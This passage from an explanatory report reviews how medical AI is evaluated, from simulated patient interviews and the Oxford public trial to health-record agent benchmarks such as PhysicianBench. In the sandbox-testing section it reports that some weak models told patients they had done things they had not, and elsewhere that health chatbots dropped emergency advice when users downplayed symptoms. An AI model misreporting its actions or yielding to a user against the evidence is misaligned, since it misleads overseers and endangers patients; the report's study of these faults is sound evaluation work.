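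Multiple-choice options raise a model's score even when its interview is weak. With options, GPT-4 got 52% right without asking any questions, about twice what guessing would give. Without options, asking follow-up questions nearly doubled its accuracy, from 13.3% to 26.4%. An interview test that ends with a multiple-choice question therefore understates how much the interview questions matter. In the invented case, a list that included carbon monoxide poisoning would suggest the diagnosis the model had failed to consider.

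Dermatologists read 180 of the skin interviews, 45 for each model, and judged the history-taking directly. GPT-4 gathered a complete relevant history in 71% of its interviews, LLaMA-2 in 51%, GPT-3.5 in 31% and Mistral in 9%. LLaMA-2 took better histories than GPT-3.5, although its diagnoses were less accurate across the whole set of cases. The dermatologists also checked whether each finished conversation pointed to one most likely diagnosis. Only 53% of GPT-4's conversations did, so the model often stopped too early.

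### SDBench

Most of the interviews in CRAFT-MD are based on exam questions a few sentences long. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, used 304 much longer and harder cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. Its test, SDBench, first gives the model two or three sentences about the patient. The model then asks questions or orders tests, in any sequence, until it commits to a diagnosis.

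A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case and releases findings only on request. It rejects vague orders, such as "blood work", but accepts specific ones, such as a complete blood count. It replies in clinical language, so it resembles a well-kept medical record more than a patient.

In early trials, the Gatekeeper answered "not available" whenever the published case did not mention a test, and players could infer that they were on the wrong track. The researchers therefore had it invent a plausible result without marking it as invented. In a sample run, it made up a biopsy report and leg X-rays that fitted Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare condition that the model under test had come to suspect. Since the Gatekeeper can see the correct diagnosis, its inventions could be more clear-cut than real results would be. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as potentially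 problematic and decided that none had given away the answer.

SDBench also puts a price on each test, to discourage models from ordering everything. Software matches each order to a billing code and looks it up in a US health system's price list from 2023. A consultation costs $300 however many questions it contains, and it ends when the player orders a test. The main results were:

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
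|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is Microsoft's set of instructions for making one model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without these instructions, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitizer, and the patient admitted drinking it. A toxicology test confirmed the diagnosis, and the total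 cost was $795.

The fourfold gap is between an AI and unaided generalists on unusually hard cases. The physicians' 19.9% came from 21 generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, but many of these cases would normally go to specialists. The physicians could not search the internet, consult a colleague or use a textbook. They also attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the models' figures cover all 304, although the models did slightly better on the newest ones.

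SDBench is also a limited guide to ordinary practice because, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, none of its patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint. A model that suspected a rare disease in everyone would spend money on unnecessary tests, but the benchmark could not measure how often the model gave healthy people a false diagnosis.

### Why accuracy falls

In CRAFT-MD, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 55.6 percentage points between the easiest condition, a vignette with answer options, and a full interview without options. Most of the fall came from removing the options, which accounts for 33 to 36 points, depending on which change is made first. Moving to an interview accounts for the other 19 to 22. These results make it less surprising that models excel in board exams but struggle with the basic exchange of a doctor's visit, which Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the senior researchers, calls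 "a striking paradox" in Harvard Medical School's news article on CRAFT-MD.

Part of the drop in scores when answer options are removed comes from ambiguous questions. Medical experts found that some of the public skin vignettes fitted several diagnoses without the options. But ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because dermatologists scored 86% on skin vignettes with options and 87% without.

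Most of the interview loss seems to come from facts that never came up in the conversation. If GPT-4 had collected the right facts but failed to piece them together, a summary should have restored most of its accuracy. With options, the summary recovered about 4 of the 19 lost points. Without options, it recovered less than one of 22, a gain that could be chance.

Poor questioning is one reason for such gaps, as the dermatologists confirmed when they read the interviews, but there are others. CRAFT-MD has no separate source of examination findings, and a patient may not know what a doctor would feel when pressing on a rash. The simulated patients also sometimes gave incomplete answers when the model asked several things at once. They used everyday words where the vignettes had used medical terms, which makes a diagnosis harder to recognise even when no fact is missing.

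Turn limits matter when they are tight. When AgentClinic cut the limit from 20 turns to 10, GPT-4's score fell by 27 points, a larger drop than CRAFT-MD found when it replaced vignettes with interviews. Allowing more than 20 turns brought no improvement, so the 20-turn limit does not appear to have held GPT-4 back. AgentClinic's image cases also suggest that having to ask for information sometimes lowers scores only slightly. On 120 cases with medical images, Claude 3.5 scored 37.2% when it received the image at the start and 35.4% when it had to request it. Three OpenAI models lost about two points each in the same comparison. The models' low scores must have come mainly from other difficulties, such as reading the image or working out what it meant.

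These estimates are for GPT-4 and its contemporaries. OpenAI's o3, which came out about two years after GPT-4, got 78.6% of SDBench's difficult cases right with no answer options and very little information at the start. This is good evidence that a model can still diagnose well when it has to ask for information, at least when the other party answers precisely and in medical language. We don't know how much accuracy o3 lost by having to ask, because Nori and colleagues did not report its score on the same cases with all the facts supplied.

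Comparable scores for newer models are scarce. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 107 AgentClinic cases on models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. On a group of open-ended tests that includes AgentClinic, GPT-5.2 came first with 64% and Gemini 3 Pro eighth with 47%. Gemini led on the tests with fixed answers. The two win rates can't be compared with Claude 3.5's 62.1% because they don't measure accuracy and they also cover other tasks, such as writing clinical notes.

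According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a study of 21 models found that chatbots were getting better at diagnosis from comprehensive information. But they still did poorly at differential diagnosis (listing possible causes) when information was lacking.

Newer interview tests try to score the conversation as well as the answer. *AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) measures accuracy, efficiency, empathy and robustness. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) builds its patients from health records and rates eight aspects of a consultation, from information gathering to the choice of medicines, with GPT-5 as the judge. If the judge is reliable, such scores could distinguish the model that failed to find out about the boiler from the model that knew nothing about carbon monoxide.

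### When the examiner questions the model

An examiner can also question the model to find out whether a correct answer rests on sound reasoning. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) distinguish a reasoning outcome, which is the conclusion, from reasoning behaviour, which is how the model reaches it. They complain that most researchers studying medical LLMs examine only the outcome.

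An examiner can challenge the model's answer with both faulty and sound objections. If the model had correctly diagnosed carbon monoxide poisoning in the invented case, the examiner might object that an oxygen reading of 98% rules it out. A good model would explain why it does not. A model that never changes its answer could also pass this challenge, so the examiner also needs objections that should change it. For example, the examiner might reveal that a blood sample taken at home during a headache had shown no carbon monoxide.

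A model can give a convincing explanation that played no part in producing its answer, so the explanation is weaker evidence of its reasoning than it seems. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that one existing scoring scheme for written reasoning cannot detect when this happens. Testers can avoid relying on the model's explanation by changing a fact and comparing the answers.

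*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes an experiment of this type, in which researchers removed important normal findings from published cases. Doctors use such findings to rule out diseases. Without them, the models' first-choice diagnosis was right about 2–3% less often on average. The models may give too little weight to normal results, or the abnormal results may have been enough to solve most of the cases. Telling which is true would require doctors' scores on the same altered cases.

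A tester can also change something that should not affect the answers. Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options on a set of 100 medical questions designed to catch inflexible reasoning. Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points between runs, compared with 2 when the order stayed the same. GPT-5.1's score varied by 5 points with shuffling and 3 without. A tester who sees a model change its diagnosis after a follow-up question should first check how much its answers vary without one.

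*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) combines both kinds of interrogation in a simulated oral exam. The model asks an examiner for bedside information and gives a provisional diagnosis, then orders investigations and gives a final one. Comparing the two diagnoses shows whether the new results corrected a mistake, introduced one or changed nothing.

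The script concordance test, which medical educators have used for decades, tests that last step on its own. Candidates read a short case, a hypothesis and one new fact, then rate how much more or less likely the fact makes the hypothesis, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. In the invented case, the hypothesis might be carbon monoxide poisoning and the new fact might be the oxygen reading of 98%. The best answer is around 0, because the reading is uninformative, but someone who took it at face value would choose −2.

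The test gives credit for an answer according to how many members of an expert panel chose it, so there is no single correct answer. Suppose ten experts choose 0, four choose −1 and one chooses −2. An answer of 0 earns the full mark, −1 earns four-tenths of a mark and −2 earns one-tenth.

In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such questions from ten international sources into a benchmark called concor.dance and compared ten models with medical students, residents and attending physicians. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* reports that the models scored much lower than they do on multiple-choice exams and were systematically overconfident. They often did worse than senior residents, according to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*. McCoy said in ICT&health's *Study* that advanced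 models overrate trivial details and fail to revise their conclusions when the facts change. Some training meant to make models more helpful had worsened their overconfidence.

The gap between scores on concor.dance and on ordinary exams proves little by itself, because experts disagree on many of these questions and even a good doctor loses marks. The comparison with senior residents is more informative because they answered the same kind of question under the same scoring. But the score measures agreement with a panel, so a model that weighed the evidence better than the panel would lose marks. The choice of panel also matters. *ER-Reason* (2025), which adapts the method to emergency medicine, used three physicians, whereas the traditional test calls for a large group.

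A script concordance test is also static, since the question supplies the new fact. A model could interpret the oxygen reading perfectly and still never ask about the husband. But interpreting new facts and asking for them may be connected, because overconfidence in a first idea could lead a model to stop asking questions too soon. That would fit the dermatologists' finding that GPT-4 often ended its interviews before the evidence pointed to one diagnosis, although neither study tested the connection.

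## Do simulated patients predict how an AI performs with real people?

In the interview tests described so far, a language model played the patient, so the scores measure how well one system questions another. A hospital would want to know how well the system does with people. To compare the two directly, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, repeated a randomised trial run from Oxford, replacing members of the public with simulated participants.

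### The Oxford trial

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine having a medical problem at home. The ten scenarios included a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), pneumonia, gallstones and a common cold. Each scenario gave the symptoms, some details of the person's life and a medical history, which was more information than participants needed to solve it.

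Participants chose the care they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Participants got credit for naming any condition on the combined list.

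The trial had three groups that used a chatbot, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the controls used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

When given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

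Information went missing in both directions. People left out facts that the models needed, so the models suggested a relevant condition less often than they did with the full text:

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full text | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to say. One participant seems to have withheld facts to check the model's suggestions against them later.

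Even more information was lost in passing from the model to the person. Models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. A model typically suggested about two conditions, and 34.0% of its suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

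The models' inconsistent advice made this harder. When two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers also checked whether MedQA scores would have predicted these results. They compared each model's score on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios with the results of the people who had used it. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. That gap is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different tasks. The scores were also largely uncorrelated, which is more informative because it means a model's exam score on a condition was a poor predictor of its users' results. Even this evidence is fairly rough, since some conditions had very few questions (six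 for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage).

### The simulated participants

In the simulated version, GPT-4o replaced the human participants. The researchers instructed it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday words, keep messages short and not invent symptoms. It talked to one of the three chatbots and then answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for 300 conversations in total.

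| | Model given the full text | Simulated participants | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right care | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |

The simulated participants did much better than real ones on both questions. On the choice of care, they scored almost the same after a conversation as the models did when given the full text.

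The simulated participants also varied far less than real people. In 26 of the 30 pairings of a scenario with a chatbot, either all ten simulated participants chose the right care or none did. Real people given the same scenario and chatbot gave a mixture of answers. Repeating each simulated conversation ten times therefore added very little information, so the total of 300 conversations overstates the amount of evidence.

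A simulation that scores too high could still be useful if the same scenarios were easy or hard for simulated participants and real people. To check this, Bean and colleagues compared simulated and real accuracy across the ten scenarios for each chatbot and fitted a straight line. The slope is the average change in real accuracy for each extra point of simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that differences in simulated accuracy between scenarios matched equal differences in real accuracy, on average, and a slope of zero would mean that simulated accuracy did not help predict real accuracy. With a slope of 0.33, if simulated participants scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people would score only about 10 points higher on it.

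The slopes for the choice of care were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. The slopes for naming conditions were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, respectively.

The slopes for care are a little more encouraging than they look. A simulation that exaggerates the differences between scenarios will have a low slope even if it ranks them correctly, and this one exaggerated them greatly, with nearly all its scores at 0% or 100%. With scores like these, a slope of 0.33 means that real people did about 33 points better on the scenarios that simulated participants got right than on the ones they got wrong. That would be quite useful for spotting hard cases, but the margin of error for GPT-4o runs from about 8 to 58 points, and for Command R+ it includes zero. The simulation showed no sign of predicting how well real people named conditions.

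### How far the result reaches

The margins are wide because there were only ten scenarios, all of them common conditions. The simulated arm was also not in the researchers' preregistered plan. They added it later to help explain the human results, which gave them more freedom in how to run and analyse it. This is a reason for some caution about the slopes, but is unlikely to explain the near-total lack of variation.

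A more serious limit is that the simulated patient was very simple. Bean and colleagues did not instruct it to forget things, misunderstand or ignore advice. It was a fair choice at the time, because they adapted the instructions from CRAFT-MD. The result therefore counts against the kind of simulated patient that researchers were using, but a more realistic one might do better.

The Oxford trial also tested more than a diagnostic interview does, because the participant made the final decision. In CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic, the model under test makes the diagnosis, and the result doesn't depend on whether the patient understands or accepts it. Much of the gap between simulated and real people could come from the participant's decision, which those two tests do not try to measure. The Oxford result is therefore less worrying for a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot asks good questions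 than for one who wants to know whether using it will make the public safer.

The trial also provides little evidence on whether tests with simulated patients can identify the best model. It included only three models, and its slopes compare scenarios rather than models. None of the three groups of users differed detectably from the control group in choosing care, so there was little difference between the models for a simulation to predict.

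All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly. The closest newer evidence is *SymptomAI* (2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five AI agents. Agents that conducted a dedicated symptom interview before diagnosing were substantially more accurate than those that let the user lead the conversation. This suggests that good questioning can recover some of what users leave out, but does not show whether users would then pick the right advice.

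Finally, the participants were real people but not real patients. They read about their symptoms and had no pain or fear. Someone who is ill might describe the problem better because they have felt it, or worse because they are frightened. Trials with patients are needed to find out which.

### Three standards for a simulated patient

Other researchers have built more elaborate simulated patients, and they judge them by different standards. Some test whether the conversations look human to raters, and some test whether the patient stays true to the facts of the case. A few test whether a chatbot gets the same score or ranking as it would with real users. This last test matters most to anyone who relies on the score, but it is also the most expensive because it requires recruiting real users.

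Simulated patients can already seem very human. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) studied 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people differed widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that separately controls the medical facts and the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, close to chance.

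*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, in which 50 psychology students recognised only 42% of the dialogues where GPT-4o played the patient. But the human dialogues came from doctors acting as patients for medical students, so the test shows that GPT-4o can pass for a doctor playing a patient, which may be easier than passing for a real patient.

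Raters can also miss differences that a count would reveal. Much the same team later compared ten models, from GPT-4o and the older Mixtral-8x7B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same kind of acted dialogue (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*). The people playing patients used about 13 words per turn. Some models came close, but several used around 40. Every model kept closer than the humans to the doctor's last question and used fewer words like "um" and "well". No model was the most human-like on every measure.

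*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) argues that judging dialogues one at a time can miss patterns across many of them. In the Oxford simulation, for example, any one conversation might have looked natural. The researchers noticed the problem only when they saw that ten supposedly different patients nearly always reached the same result.

Simulated patients must also stay true to the case, which gets harder as they become more lifelike. A language model told to act confused may invent a symptom, and the doctor model then loses marks for following a false lead. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) checks each reply before the doctor model sees it. One model writes the patient's reply without knowing the diagnosis. A checker breaks the reply into separate medical claims and compares each one with the patient's record, using a large medical dictionary to recognise everyday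 wording. "My chest feels heavy" passes for a patient with chest pain, but "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the patient does not have diabetes. If a claim fails, the patient model rewrites the reply.

Without the checker, the simulated patient invented symptoms 24.2% of the time. Instructions alone reduced this to 17.8%, and the full system to 6.7%. The average realism rating fell slightly, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5. The human ratings of the system came from just one physician and one nurse.

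To make simulated patients both varied and accurate, *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combines 170 patient profiles built from hospital records with 37 personas. Thirty-six of the personas combine one of six personalities, such as distrustful or overanxious, with one of three levels of language ability and one of two levels of memory. The last is a highly confused patient. Four clinicians talked to the simulator and rated it 3.89 out of 4 on average. They knew which persona it was meant to play, so their ratings mainly show that it follows its instructions. The profiles also cover only five diseases, which the researchers chose partly because a doctor can tell them apart from the conversation alone.

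A simulated patient can also be good enough for teaching but not for testing. In *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one part selects the facts to reveal and another puts them into words. In a four-week study, students who practised with it learned about as much as those who practised with patient actors. A simulated patient that is somewhat too helpful can still help students learn, but it would inflate test scores.

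### How much difficult patients lower the scores

In these richer simulators, the patient's behaviour has a large effect on the results. Mansouri and colleagues' simulator can make a patient forgetful, emotional, rambling, secretive, unfamiliar with medical terms or attached to a theory from the internet, each at several levels of severity. They gave every patient two of these traits and tested seven open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 300 cases. Accuracy fell for every model, by 15.3 to 24.5 percentage points. The strongest, Qwen-2.5-72B, dropped from 84.5% to 69.2%, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, from 58.0% to 33.5%. Conversations also became 34–55% longer.

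The most common cause of failure was that the model followed a patient who wandered off the subject. In one example, a patient with pneumonia rambled about a family trip, and the model started looking for infections caught while travelling. In other cases the model failed to clarify an everyday phrase such as "sugar problems", or settled on a diagnosis too soon.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, looked at a single trait in more depth. They turned 1,273 MedQA questions into consultations in which the patient had already decided on a wrong diagnosis and kept arguing for it. The patient still mentioned the facts that pointed the other way, but played them down. The main results were:

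| Model | Ordinary patient | Patient convinced of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

Each question had four options, so GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing. When the researchers gave the finished conversation to a second model, o1-mini, for the final decision, most systems regained 10 to 39 points. The conversation therefore often still contained the facts needed for a correct answer, though part of the gain must come from o1-mini reasoning better than the smaller models.

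In the study by Zuo and colleagues, switching from written questions to consultations with ordinary simulated patients changed accuracy by six points at most, whereas GPT-4 lost 19 points when CRAFT-MD made the same switch. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but the patients also behaved very differently. Zuo and colleagues had their patient open with a detailed account of the case, including test findings, while the doctor in CRAFT-MD had to ask for most of the facts. A designer can therefore make interviewing seem to have little effect on accuracy, or to reduce it sharply, by deciding how much the patient volunteers.

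The same goes for the size of the falls. Mansouri and colleagues found that one difficult trait lowered scores by 9.7 points on average, so their figure of 15 to 25 points depends on their decision to use two. Research on how patients communicate supports each trait, but it does not establish which mix of traits, or what severity, a particular clinic should expect. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated a strong form of bias, not the full range found in real consultations. These experiments are good evidence that models, especially smaller ones, are vulnerable to difficult patients, but poor evidence of how many points a model would lose in practice.

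Matos and colleagues started from a better basis, studying real conversations before designing their simulated patients. They tested how well four models judged urgency with five types of patient, in 1,164 cases that clinicians graded, and found that how a patient communicated could significantly change the result. However, they tested realism by checking whether people could spot the simulated conversations. A chatbot could still do better or worse with these patients than with the people they imitate.

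### Predicting real users' results

Among these medical studies, only the Oxford trial set out to compare a chatbot's results with simulated and real users on the same tasks. Similar research outside medicine has found similar problems. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who used an AI agent for retail tasks. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. This makes it more plausible that the smaller differences between patient models in AgentClinic were real. Two laboratories could also report different scores for the same system only because they chose different simulated users.

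*ChatBench* (2025) compared real and simulated people answering test questions with an AI's help, and its findings were similar to the Oxford trial's. GPT-4o, playing the user, could not reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do, with every attempt succeeding on far too many questions. After the researchers trained the simulator further on real conversations, it came much closer to the real results on questions it had not seen.

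Training simulated patients on real conversations is probably the most promising way to improve them, because they could learn mistakes people make that no designer thought of. Writing longer descriptions of difficult personalities still relies on the designer's idea of how patients behave. The Oxford team has published its conversations, so others could train a simulated patient on some of the scenarios and test whether it predicts people's results on the rest. This would be a small test, with only ten scenarios, and the simulator would also need checking against newer chatbots, since people may behave differently when a chatbot asks better questions.

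Simulated patients can help find an AI's faults even if they don't predict its scores. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test three health chatbots already in use on WhatsApp, for breathing problems in India, hearing problems in South Africa and diabetes in Kenya. Local staff compared the simulated users' messages with samples of past conversations and asked for changes until the simulated users seemed representative. The researchers also had to instruct the simulated users explicitly to be resistant and to play down their symptoms, because language models are unrealistically cooperative by default.

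The chatbots often recognised an emergency at first, then backed down when the user downplayed it without giving any new medical information. One user who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, then suggested that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot agreed that this "can be normal", although she needed to be seen immediately. MedGemma and general models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the same fault.

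The two lead authors work at UserTrace, a company that would benefit if developers adopted this kind of testing. But readers can judge the fault from the conversation itself. One believable example is enough to show that a chatbot needs fixing, but estimating how often it would endanger someone requires knowing how many real users talk this way.

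## What does a simulated hospital need in order to test an AI's decisions?

Unlike a chatbot in an interview test, some AI agents can order scans or change prescriptions. To test such an agent, researchers need at least a working copy of an electronic health record that can receive its orders, and a way to check what the agent did in it. If the test is also meant to show whether the agent's decisions were good for the patient, researchers need some way to work out how the patient would have responded, which is much harder.

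### Reading and writing a health record

Most of these sandboxes use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard interface for exchanging health data that the major vendors of hospital record systems support. FHIR divides a record into structured entries called resources, such as an Observation for a blood result or a MedicationRequest for a prescription. A program reads resources with a GET request and creates them with a POST request.

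Suppose a doctor asks an agent to check a patient's potassium and correct it if it is low. The agent sends a GET request with the patient's number and the standard code for a potassium test. The latest result the server returns is 2.9 millimoles per litre, which is below the lower limit of about 3.5. The agent then sends a POST request for a prescription that names the drug, the dose and how to give it. A script checks the work by searching the record for a potassium order and comparing it with the one the test's designers expected.

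MedAgentBench, a Stanford University test, has 300 tasks of roughly this size. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, physicians wrote the tasks, and the virtual record system holds 100 realistic patient profiles with 785,000 entries. An agent gets one attempt at each task and must finish it within eight rounds of requests. In the original study, success rates ranged from 4.0% to 69.67%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored highest.

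Newer models score close to the test's maximum. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported scores of 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Their own model, built at the company Actava AI, scored 94.0%, ahead of Claude by about one task in 300. They kept the test's tasks out of the training data but used scores on the test to decide which rounds of training to keep, which gave their model an advantage over the others.

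Chen and colleagues also examined the errors of the model they started from. It often identified the right action but wrote an order that the server rejected because a required field was missing or a code was wrong. A hospital would want to know about such errors, but they reveal little about the model's clinical judgment.

### Longer tasks

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes MedAgentBench for mostly testing single steps, such as looking up one result or placing one order, and for assessing the action an agent intended without verifying that the record changed correctly. *PhysicianBench* has 100 longer tasks across 21 specialties, adapted from electronic consultations at Stanford, the same kind of material that NOHARM uses. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. The agent might have to find relevant results from several past visits, work out what they mean,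 order further tests, prescribe a drug and write a note.

Each task runs on its own server, which holds a real patient's record with dates, personal details and some clinical values altered. The agent has 14 tools for searching the record, creating orders and saving documents, and it gets only the information it requests. After the task, the researchers delete the server so that nothing the agent did can affect the next task.

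Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, which they grade in three ways. A script checks whether the record now contains a particular order, such as a statin at the right dose. For a calculation, such as a patient's risk of stroke, a language model extracts the figure from the agent's note and a script compares it with the figure calculated from the record. A language model marks clinical reasoning and written notes against a rubric. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks and checkpoints.

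The researchers ran every model three times. The table puts their results beside the MedAgentBench scores from Chen and colleagues.

| Model | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench, average single attempt | PhysicianBench, success in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 31.7% | 18.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 29.3% | 18.0% |
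| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% | 3.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on the short tasks and 40 points lower on the long ones. A hospital that chose between them using only MedAgentBench could easily pick the worse model for complicated work.

The PhysicianBench scores make agents look worse than they are, because an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and tasks average 6.7 checkpoints. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 46% of the tasks. That rule is reasonable for a system that would work unsupervised, since one missed step can harm a patient, but it is harsh for a system whose work a doctor will review.

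About half of all failed checkpoints were failures of reasoning, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached a clearly wrong conclusion. More often they left out something, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an action was missing, the agent had usually recommended it in its note but never placed the order. A static test would have given full credit for the recommendation, which is a good reason to check the record as well as the answer.

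In June 2026, GPT-5.5 still ranked first on the public leaderboard run by HealthRex, the Stanford group behind PhysicianBench, but stronger models have appeared since. HealthAgentBench (Qianchu Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test that covers every stage of a patient's care and many types of data. It is built around complete clinical workflows, in which an agent gets minimal instructions and must explore raw health data. Its 54 tasks fall into seven categories, each with its own environment.

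### What a check of the record can miss

An agent can produce the right entry for the wrong reason. *ART* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks in MedAgentBench's record system. Both models retrieved a value correctly every time, but when they had to combine results from a 24-hour window, GPT-4o-mini got 28% right and Claude 64%. According to the study, some of the answers scored as correct may have been luck. An agent that searches the wrong period can still come across the right number, but the same mistake would give a wrong answer for another patient.

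An agent can also carry out a request perfectly when it should have questioned it. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical agents whose patient wants an appointment. Both book it correctly, but only one also asks about the symptoms, notices a risk from the patient's medicines and arranges an urgent video consultation. A script that checks only for a valid booking would give both agents the same mark.

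Amazon's test scores the conversation as well as the actions. A simulated patient talks to an agent that can book appointments, manage prescriptions and arrange telehealth visits in a sandbox. Across 1,200 scenarios, the pass rate for judging urgency ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. The weakest models also sometimes told patients they had done things they hadn't. A tester can catch this only because the sandbox keeps its own log of actions. The strongest models failed on safety or on carrying out tasks in 1–3% of cases.

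These scores also depend partly on the software around the model, often called a harness, which decides what the model sees, passes its requests to the tools and handles errors. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) ran eight agents on 342 tasks, including all of PhysicianBench, with and without a harness they had designed for healthcare. They kept the model, instructions, tools and limits the same. With three attempts allowed per task, success rates were higher with the harness in 19 of 24 combinations of agent and test.

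Differences of this kind may explain why GPT-5.5 scored lower on MedAgentBench than GPT-4.1, a much older model. Warner and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 scored 91.0% in the test's second version, and 98.0% once its developers had added a memory component. GPT-5.5 scored 89.4% with a different set-up. A hospital should therefore test the complete product it intends to use, since another company's result with the same underlying model may not apply.

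A sandbox can include a simulated patient as well as a full record. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) builds both from the same real hospital cases, so an agent has to handle a doctor's vague requests, a patient's ambiguous answers and the record system together. Even the strongest models were far from reliable. But if the simulated patient is too cooperative, the sandbox has the same weakness described for interview tests.

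### Decisions the real doctors never made

In PhysicianBench, an agent's prescription changes only the patient's record, and checkpoints determine whether the prescription was sensible. A test that continues past that point has to show the agent what happened next, but an old record shows only what happened after the real doctors' decisions.

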